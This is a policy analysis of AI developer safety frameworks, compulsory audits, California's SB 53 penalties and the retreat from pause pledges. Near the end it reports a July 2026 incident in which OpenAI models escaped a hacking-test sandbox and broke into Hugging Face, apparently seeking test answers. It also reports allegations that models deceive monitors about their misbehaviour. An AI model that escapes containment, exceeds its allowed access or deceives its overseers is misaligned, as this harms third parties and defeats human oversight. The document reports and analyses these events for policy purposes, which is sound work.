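The association had several reasons for the change. In 1988, laws and regulations covered only 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required. By 2002 they covered 75%, so membership no longer meant very much. The optional visits from verification teams had also failed to convince critics. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 Responsible Care facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that only 58% responded and few of those answered all nine. When the group repeated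 the exercise in 1998, two years after the association introduced formal verification, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

Under the new rules, independent accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Every member had to complete a first round of audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years. A company could combine the audit with one for ISO 14001. Like that standard, the rules required auditors to examine the management system and companies to show progress, but did not limit how much a plant could release.

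Vidovic and colleagues used the change to test whether audits reduce pollution. Using data from 1995 to 2010, they compared how air emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that emissions from both groups would have changed in the same way without the audits. Any extra fall at members' plants counts as the effect of certification.

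Their preliminary results, in a conference draft, do show an extra fall. But they also found that members' plants emitted more than other plants throughout, and that the speed at which their emissions were falling, relative to the others, did not change after 2005. One explanation is that members made a single cut when the audits arrived and then carried on as before. The arithmetic of the method could also produce this pattern. The equation in the draft uses the amount that a plant emits, and when one group starts with more pollution, an equal percentage cut removes a larger amount. An invented example shows the problem:

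| Average emissions per plant | Before 2005 | After 2005 | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 200 tons | 160 tons | −40 tons | −20% |
| Other plants | 100 tons | 80 tons | −20 tons | −20% |

Both groups of plants have cut their emissions by a fifth, and the audits have made no difference. Comparing the cuts in tons would still attribute a reduction of 20 tons per plant to the audits.

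The membership data raise two more doubts. Vidovic and colleagues had no membership records for 2002 to 2004, so they assumed that firms that were members in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed in throughout. They also counted a firm as a member only if it had obtained certification. This excluded firms that could not or would not pass an audit, and the remaining firms may have been more committed.

At about the same time, the association also replaced its old codes with a management system based on the same plan, do, check, act cycle as ISO 14001, and required members to disclose environmental information on its website. If pollution did fall more at members' plants, the new system or the disclosure might have been responsible, and the audits might have added nothing. King and colleagues tried to solve this problem for ISO 14001, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of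 changes made at the same time.

Li and colleagues applied the same method to accidents. They studied 1,460 facilities belonging to 956 firms from 1995 to 2010, and found that compulsory certification had no significant effect on accidents overall, accidents that involved a breach of the Responsible Care or process safety codes, or fatal accidents. The result did not change when they accounted for the firms' decision to join.

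They suggest that plants already had good reason to prevent accidents, so audits gave them no further incentive. In their view, certification helps where a voluntary programme is failing, as Responsible Care was with pollution, and adds little where the programme already works. This explanation would reconcile the results, but it relies on the preliminary finding that pollution fell after 2005 and on the earlier, also uncertain, estimate that Responsible Care had greatly reduced accidents.

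Li and colleagues may also have had too few accidents to detect an effect. If serious accidents were about as common as in the earlier research, their data would contain only about 250 to 350 over 16 years. Dividing those between members and non-members, and between the years before and after 2005, leaves groups so small that a worthwhile reduction of, say, 15% could easily go undetected. The catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks aim to prevent should be much rarer, so counting them is unlikely to show whether AI audits work.

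### What an AI auditor would certify

Three new state laws will expand the role of outside auditors in AI. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, while California's AB 1405 and SB 813 concern the people and organisations that do the checking. The older studies suggest that the effect will depend on what the auditor must certify, who chooses and pays the auditor, and who sees the findings.

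An auditor can certify a process or a result. Take the developer that promised an independent laboratory test of every new model. To audit the process, the auditor would check the laboratory contract, the date of the laboratory's report and the model's release date. This would catch a skipped test. To audit the result, the auditor would have to find out whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, perhaps by repeating part of the test with the safeguards switched off. That requires different skills, much more access and agreement on how much help is too much.

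Illinois's audits will work most like ISO 14001 if they compare a developer's conduct with its own framework. Potoski and Prakash's study of compliance is then the closest guide, and it gives some grounds for optimism. A large developer can break its framework through confusion as well as deliberately. One team might retrain a model without realising that another team must then reassess it. An annual audit gives the company a reason to keep track of such duties and makes a deliberate breach harder to hide.

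The comparison is limited because a developer may be able to change its framework before an audit, while a plant could not change air pollution law.

Making audits compulsory also removes part of the reason Potoski and Prakash expected certification to work. A plant that paid for an ISO 14001 certificate could distinguish itself from its competitors, which gave it a reason to keep the certificate. If every large developer must have an audit, an audit won't distinguish one from another. Compulsory audits will have to work mainly in other ways, either because someone acts on the breaches they find or because enough detail is published for outsiders to tell a good audit from a bad one.

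AB 1405 regulates auditors and leaves the content of audits to other rules. SB 813, which provides for independent checks on AI systems, could bring audits closer to measuring results. Verification would test the model itself if a standard specified how the model must perform when someone asks for help with a dangerous pathogen. A standard that only required the developer to have a procedure for such requests would lead to a certificate much like ISO 14001's.

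### Who chooses the auditor and who sees the findings

A company that wants an ISO 14001 certificate hires and pays the certification body, and it can hire a different one next time. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the work. Yearly audits strengthen this conflict of interest because the auditor has more future income to protect, but they also give a careless company less time to lapse between visits.

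AB 1405's independence requirements, which start in 2029, address part of the problem. They could, for instance, stop an auditor from also consulting for the developer it audits. But a developer may still be able to pick the auditor on the register with the strongest reputation for leniency, unless California adopts a separate proposal to license auditors and assign them to developers. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028, a year before California's independence requirements, which apply only to audits covered by California's law.

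The studies of ISO 14001 offer no direct evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor, because plants paid for their own audits and there was no comparison group with publicly assigned auditors. Potoski and Prakash found an improvement in legal compliance under this arrangement. If the finding is real, a system in which the client pays is not bound to fail, though more independent auditors might have produced a larger improvement.

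Audit findings could go to the company, the state or the public. Under the White House accord they go to a board committee, which could help directors who want to know about problems but puts no outside pressure on those who don't. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep records that would let an investigator reconstruct a bad audit after something had gone wrong, but these are much less useful to someone deciding today whether to trust a developer.

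King and colleagues' results suggest that outsiders who can't look inside a company have the most to gain from certification. Distant customers seemed to want certificates, while regulators, who could inspect a plant themselves, apparently had less use for them. In AI, the state is closer to the position of a distant customer, because California's Attorney General has no routine way of finding out that a developer has broken its framework. An audit report would provide one if it reached the Attorney General, but not if it stayed with the board.

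Developers may object that they will be less frank with an auditor whose report could end up in court. American states faced the same argument about environmental audits, and about 25 of them gave some legal protection to firms that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Potoski and Prakash found no sign that plants in these states were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certificates. Plants there also spent about six percentage points more of their time out of compliance than plants in other states. The protection may not have caused this, since states with many violations might have been more likely to offer it. The study also did not measure how open managers were with auditors, which matters more when the audit is compulsory. Still, it gives little support to the idea that audits work only if prosecutors never see them.

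## Whether developers promise less once promises are enforceable

An audit that compares a developer's conduct with its own framework can't be stricter than that framework, so these audits would be weaker if the threat of a fine led developers to promise less. Studies of the chemical industry can't settle whether this would happen, because Responsible Care had no numerical targets for firms to lower, and no official could fine a member for breaking its codes.

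The AI developers' own documents are better evidence. Four leading developers have weakened promises to stop work on dangerous models. But some developers were loosening their policies before SB 53, and the clearest weakening is in a document that the Act does not make binding.

### Choosing how much to promise

A developer writing a framework decides how strict each promise will be and how precisely to word it. A stricter promise earns more trust from customers, employees and officials, but it costs more to keep and is easier to break. The developer's gain from a promise is therefore:

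gain = trust earned − cost of keeping the promise − (number of breaches × cost of each breach)

A law such as SB 53 raises the cost of each breach by adding lawyers' fees and a possible fine.

Suppose that a developer releases ten models a year. (The numbers here are invented, and the units are arbitrary.) An independent test costs 1 unit. Two of the ten tests run late, and waiting for each late result costs another 10 units in lost sales. Skipping a promised test does 2 units of harm through bad publicity. The developer can promise to test every model, which gains it 20 units of trust, or only its three most capable, which gains it 9. It can book those three tests early enough that they are never late.

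If the promise is voluntary, the developer does best by promising to test every model and then skipping the two late tests. Its gain is 20 − 8 − 4 = 8, compared with 9 − 3 = 6 for the narrower promise.

Now suppose a law adds an expected legal cost of 12 units to each breach. Skipping a test would then cost 14 units, so the developer would rather run it and wait, which costs 11. Keeping the broad promise would cost 8 + 22 = 30 units, 10 more than the trust is worth, so the developer promises to test three models instead.

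| Situation | Promise | Tests run | Breaches | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Every model | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Enforceable promise, developer sets the standard | Three models | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| State requires a test of every model | Every model | 10 | 0 | −10 |

With the penalty, the developer stops breaking its promises but runs three tests instead of eight. If the state sets a minimum of ten tests, the developer can't promise fewer, so it runs all ten. A minimum of three would change nothing. The gain of −10 excludes any benefit to the public and the developer's profit from selling the models. Because of that profit, the developer would probably keep releasing them.

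This developer will narrow its promise once the legal penalty for a breach exceeds 1 unit, but it will wait for a late test only if the penalty exceeds 9. A modest fine could therefore lead developers to promise less and still be too weak to enforce a state minimum.

The developer could also keep the broad promise and add "where feasible". If the vaguer version earned 15 units of trust and nobody could prove a breach, the developer would gain 7, more than it would from the narrow promise. It would run the same eight tests and skip the same two as before the law, but its record would now be clean.

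An enforceable promise should be more believable, so it may earn more trust, which would help the case for enforcement. If the trust earned by the broad and narrow promises rose in the same proportion, the developer would choose the broad one once trust reached about two and a half times its old level. Nobody has measured this effect on trust for AI developers, so the model alone can't show whether enforcement makes promises weaker or stronger.

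The cost of a delay also depends on competitors. Most of the 10 units might be sales lost to rivals that release first. If the state made every rival wait too, a delay might cost only 3 units, and ten tests would cost 16 units instead of 30. A developer could therefore refuse to make a promise alone but sincerely support a law that imposed it on everyone.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

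Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends much more than it promises. Suppose a model could help a team with expert backing make a pathogen far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model won't significantly raise the chance of a catastrophe, even if someone steals the weights. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses.

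Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, such as one that could achieve two years of AI progress in one year, measured at the 2018–2024 pace.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
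- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

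Anthropic mainly argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet. In its announcement, Anthropic also said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue confidently that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

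Anthropic gave two further reasons in the announcement. Politicians had turned from regulation towards competitiveness, and one company acting alone might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. RAND, a research organisation, describes the highest level on its security scale for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards loosely enough that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would go against the policy's purpose.

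Critics disagreed about how bad the change was. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and thought the earlier text had clearly presented its commitments as unconditional. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that the company had basically given up on hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly rather than silently break them later.

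### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers have retreated too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached red lines. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

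OpenAI made its change in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models. OpenAI may do so only if it acknowledges the adjustment publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's.

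Suppose a rival releases a model that gives novices meaningful help with a known pathogen and blocks few dangerous requests. OpenAI might argue, perhaps correctly, that anyone seeking such help could now get it from the rival, so relaxing its own filters would add little risk. But if every developer reserved the same right, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. The institute's reviewers worry about this kind of race to the bottom. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival would slow such a race but not necessarily stop it.

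The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Under the April 2026 version, the company releases a model externally only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This is still a condition on release, but a developer can meet it by deciding that more risk is acceptable. The institute also could not identify one body with clear responsibility for the decision.

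The reviewers thought Meta had also retreated on pausing and had narrowed the risks its framework covered. Meta considers only outcomes that meet four criteria. One is that the outcome must be "net-new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in that way without general-purpose AI. A company can promise less by narrowing what it counts as a danger, even if it leaves its promised response unchanged.

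The finding is easiest to check for Anthropic, which keeps old versions of its framework online with a log of changes. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it depends more on how the reviewers read the texts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the finding as companies "quietly walking back" their commitments. The word "quietly" doesn't fit Anthropic well, since it published its reasons at length.

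All four companies had also promised at Seoul to halt if they couldn't keep a model's risks below their thresholds, but they were always free to change their approach if they published their reasons.

### A separate document for the law

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of the Act and of other regulators. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices as competition intensified. Within two months, the company openly dropped the voluntary policy's unilateral pledge to pause.

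The Future of Life Institute compared the compliance framework of March 2026 with version 3.2 of the voluntary policy.

| Subject | Voluntary policy | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | The most extreme, such as threats to human existence | Large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Two capability thresholds | The same two thresholds |
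| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two thresholds |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Two thresholds, still exploratory |
| Risk that remains after safeguards | Anthropic may take its competitors' models into account | Anthropic considers the scale and probability of harm |

The compliance framework is shorter than the voluntary policy, but it covers more kinds of risk and less extreme harms. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include some cyberattacks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to consider manipulation, so Anthropic covers both in its compliance framework, although its voluntary policy has no threshold for either. This is roughly what the model predicts when the state sets a minimum. But the state has set a minimum list of risks to cover rather than a minimum level of safety, and Anthropic still describes its thresholds in words that leave room for judgement.

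Several of Anthropic's promises appear to be only in the voluntary policy:

- to delay a highly capable model in the two competitive situations;
- to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months;
- to have outside experts review some of those reports;
- to get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparing its risks with its competitors';
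- to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and report whether it meets them.

If Anthropic skipped a Risk Report, it would break its own policy but probably not its statutory framework. Falsely claiming to have published one could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

A company that feared liability would divide its promises this way, putting familiar practices in the enforceable document and more ambitious ones elsewhere. Anthropic's description partly fits, since it wrote that much of the compliance framework reflects practices it had followed for years. Another, simpler explanation is that Anthropic did not write its voluntary policy to fit SB 53's definitions or the subjects the law covers. Anthropic states in that policy that it will meet differing legal requirements through separate documents.

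The Future of Life Institute's comparison includes a separate compliance framework only for Anthropic. Other developers may have one too, since the institute was comparing safety policies rather than checking legal compliance. A developer that uses its main policy as its statutory framework makes the whole policy enforceable, including any exceptions. If OpenAI did this, it could still relax its safeguards after a rival's release, but it would break the law if it did so without publicly acknowledging it.

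A detailed compliance document does not necessarily describe a safe company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws on the EU code and SB 53. It covers outside evaluators, security for model weights and regular reassessment, and has blanks for the developer to fill in. METR says it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels", or that it would recommend such a framework if no regulation required one.

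### Promises that developers added

Some frameworks have also become more demanding. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Meta made one of the clearer additions to its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) described an earlier version that gave examples of safeguards, such as filtering misuse and releasing a model in stages, but prescribed no fixed set. The April 2026 replacement describes measures for each category of risk, which Meta expects to withstand realistic attackers. It also explains how Meta will assess whether humans could lose control of a model, starting with a check for the minimum capabilities needed and moving to harder, more realistic tasks. Meta still doesn't disclose specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological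 risks.

Google DeepMind's update added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models the company uses internally, though the reviewers thought the company had abandoned its pause commitments.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic added some commitments and retreated from others. An outside reviewer of a Risk Report can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, shouldn't depend entirely on similar companies for revenue, and may publish criticism of Anthropic. But Anthropic must arrange a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge the risk themselves. When Anthropic announced the policy, none of its models required a review.

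The Roadmap is a small test of promises that nobody can enforce. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects. This is progress, although launching a project is much easier than achieving its purpose.

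Most of these additions commit a developer to analyse more risks or publish more about them. A developer can do both without waiting for anyone else, and usually without delaying a release by much. The promises that became weaker were about stopping, and a developer that stops could lose its lead. A framework can therefore become longer and more informative while leaving the developer freer to continue.

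### Whether SB 53 caused the weakening

Some of the loosening came too early for SB 53 to be an obvious cause. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It faced no fine for missing the deadline, but that October it extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

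OpenAI's clause about competitors followed in April 2025. In May, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights from theft. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put the safeguards based on this standard into effect the same month, so it may have weakened the promise because it would soon have to keep it.

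SB 53 took shape after these changes. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 was based on recommendations that a state working group had published in June, and it didn't yet specify the size of the penalty. Developers might still have expected a law like it, because the 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required reasonable safeguards and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The timing makes it less likely that SB 53 prompted the changes, but a more general fear of regulation could have.

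Developers cite competition and the lack of federal rules. They would have little reason to admit that they feared a fine, so their explanations can't settle the question. Anthropic's other conduct is more informative. When it endorsed SB 53, it listed among the bill's merits that companies would have to honour their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a further-reaching law requiring developers to show how they had mitigated specified catastrophic risks and to answer to an agency with power to act. A company worried mainly about liability would be unlikely to ask for more of it, whereas one worried about falling behind less careful rivals might well do so, as in the model. However, supporting a law that may never pass carries little risk.

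Competition and fear of liability should have different effects, which researchers could look for in dated versions of the frameworks.

| Comparison | If fear of liability is the cause | If competition is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory and voluntary documents | The statutory document weakens more | Both weaken, wherever the costly promises are |
| Developers covered by SB 53 and others | Covered developers weaken their promises more | Developers with close rivals do, whether covered or not |
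| Cheap promises that are easy to miss, such as publishing results within 14 days | Developers soften or delete them | Developers mostly leave them alone |
| Expensive promises that are easy to keep, such as reserving computing power for safety research | Developers mostly leave them alone | Developers cut them |

Anthropic may have removed its pledge to pause because of competition or because of the law, since the pledge was both expensive and legally risky. The pledge was in a voluntary policy that SB 53 didn't oblige Anthropic to follow, which points towards competition. The law may also have discouraged Anthropic from putting such a pledge in its compliance framework in the first place, but a comparison of published versions wouldn't show this.

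Two other developers provide modest evidence against a general retreat from enforceable promises. The Future of Life Institute examined main frameworks dated April 2025 for OpenAI and August 2025 for xAI. So neither company had weakened its main text in the first five months of SB 53, although both could have done so by publishing a new version and a justification within 30 days. They may have seen no danger in their existing wording, which in OpenAI's case included the clause about competitors.

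Comparing developers covered by SB 53 with those that aren't would be the most convincing test, but there are few to compare. METR listed twelve developers with published frameworks, including smaller companies such as Magic and Cohere that may fall below the law's thresholds. These smaller companies also face different competitors and build less capable models than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. With so few companies, one developer's decision to rewrite its policy could change the result.

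## Whether the legal penalty is strong enough to change conduct

Even when a promise stays in a framework, the developer can still have a financial incentive to break it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when organisations that promise to police themselves actually do so. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law, from 1993 to 2003.

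Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation was least effective at the facilities that most needed to improve. The researchers conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters firms.

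The finding about threats concerns why a facility made its promise, so it is not an argument against fines. A manager who volunteers to look for leaks probably wants to find them, while one who agrees under threat may only want to satisfy the official. Both would have more reason to look if an inspector might visit.

SB 53 doesn't fit these conditions well. Large developers must now publish a framework or face a fine, so they make their promises under threat, although the leading developers wrote their first frameworks voluntarily. The Act also doesn't create any inspectors. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires could help him investigate a suspected breach, but such investigations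 are far from close, regular surveillance.

The comparison is loose. The industrial facilities had to obey pollution rules they hadn't written, and regulators may have watched some of them for reasons that would have made them improve anyway, such as complaints from neighbours.

### One million dollars

OpenAI's chief financial officer said that the company's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, passed $20 billion in 2025. SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million, which is 0.005% of $20 billion. The table compares OpenAI with a company that only just meets the Act's revenue threshold for large developers.

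| Developer | Yearly revenue | Maximum fine as a share of revenue | Time needed to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company at the threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| OpenAI, at its 2025 rate | $20 billion | 0.005% | 26 minutes |

Revenue overstates what a company can afford, because the company has to pay its costs first. A better test is whether breaking a promise would save more than the fine. Suppose a developer with OpenAI's revenue, about $385 million a week, has promised an independent laboratory test, and the result will be a week late. If waiting would cost the developer 1% of a week's revenue, or $3.85 million, it would save money by skipping the test even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine.

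The developer may well never pay a fine. If the chance of a fine is one in four, the expected fine for one violation is $250,000, and the developer would have to commit 16 violations before the expected fines exceeded the cost of waiting. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so a court might find only one.

For a company at the threshold, 1% of a week's sales is only about $96,000, which is less than the expected cost of even a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine. The flat cap therefore deters the smallest of the large developers much more than the biggest, which are more likely to have the most capable models. The EU instead caps fines at 3% of turnover, so a company with $20 billion in sales could owe $600 million.

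### Costs beyond the fine

A developer that breaks its framework also risks its reputation. OpenAI's conduct after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026 suggests that reputational pressure can be expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and no SB 53 fine had forced it to take either step.

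But that incident had a victim, which announced the attack before OpenAI did. If a developer skips a laboratory test and nothing goes wrong, people outside the company may never find out. Reputation is therefore a weaker deterrent for the breaches where SB 53 is most needed.

Lawsuits can cost far more than $1 million. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that by November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had harmed children and vulnerable adults. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company after the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A developer in this position has to pay lawyers and hand over documents, and a judge may order it to change how it operates.

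These costs strengthen SB 53 only if breaking a framework makes them larger. Breaking one might do so, because someone suing over an AI-assisted attack could show the court a written safety promise that the developer hadn't kept. Lawyers for Canadian chemical firms worried about a similar risk in the 1980s. But a developer can also face a ruinous lawsuit after following its framework fully, and fear of that kind of lawsuit gives it no extra reason to keep its promises.

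Whistleblowers mainly raise the chance of getting caught. In the example above, if an employee were certain to report the skipped test, the expected fine would rise from $250,000 to $1 million, still well below the $3.85 million cost of waiting. To deter the developer, the report would also have to harm it in some other way, perhaps by alarming its customers or investors.

Together these costs could easily exceed the fine, and for a company of OpenAI's size they probably account for most of whatever deterrence SB 53 provides. They are also harder to predict than the fine, and a manager under pressure to release a model may find it easy to assume they won't arise.

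### A dispute over OpenAI's own wording

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. The dispute concerned a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework.

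OpenAI's framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" and that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model. It wrote there that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have this ability.

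If high cyber risk alone was enough to trigger the requirement, OpenAI broke its framework. If the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, whether OpenAI complied depends on how well it measured that autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

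OpenAI wrote the condition, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether the model met it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release.

The dispute is a little surprising because changing the plan would have been easy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

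SB 53 doesn't treat a clarification in a product's safety report as a revision of the framework. OpenAI had to publish and justify a new version within 30 days if its explanation materially changed what the framework required, but not if the explanation only spelled out what the company had always meant. An outsider would find it hard to prove which was true without internal messages from before the release.

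OpenAI's sincerity may also matter less than it seems, because the Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect what OpenAI said about its compliance but doesn't cover a failure to comply. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still owe a fine for the missing safeguards. But a prosecutor would probably rather not base the first case under a new law on a sentence with two plausible meanings.

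Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint at least shows that outsiders can use a published framework to challenge a developer. It also gives developers a reason to prefer vague wording, since OpenAI would have had less to argue if the disputed sentence had been clearer. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, an official would have had to approve the framework and could have asked what that sentence meant before anyone relied on it.

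### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

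KQED reported that California law didn't require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

Neither reason is quite right. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion is in that part of the definition and applies only to a test designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and as KQED itself points out, nobody told the models to leave the test environment.

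The incident can be compared with each part of the Act's definition:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no reported damage near $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
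| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test for that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the models deceived OpenAI |

Only the last row leaves much room for argument. A model can get past a control without deceiving anyone. Bonta has since alleged, in a passage quoted by the Associated Press, that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If they did this during the July intrusion, and if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, OpenAI may have had to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it.

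The claim that the incident was not reportable is therefore plausible, but the public facts don't settle it. OpenAI may have reported it anyway. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, and the state keeps incident reports confidential.

Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion, other parts of SB 53 could apply. The Attorney General could ask whether OpenAI had kept the commitments in its framework on the risks of using its models internally, and whether it had made misleading statements about those risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a Politico report that the incident fell outside both the disclosure and the enforcement rules. That claim seems too broad unless someone has compared OpenAI's conduct with its framework.

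The intrusion still exposed a serious gap in SB 53, because hundreds of AI agents can attack a real company without clearly triggering a law written for dangerous AI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, but SB 53 hadn't forced any of the three companies to disclose. Other developers may have had incidents and said nothing. State senator Scott Wiener told KQED he still thought his law was strong but didn't consider the work finished.

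### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had lobbied against the bill the year before and supported the law only after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined these as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to stop models getting round a company's internal controls.

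OpenAI's definition would clearly cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a case where a model disabled its developer's own monitoring without reaching another company, which could be an equally important warning. The stricter security requirements might prevent some such cases, but they would not ensure that the state learns when security has failed. A developer can also monitor its models carefully and keep the results to itself.

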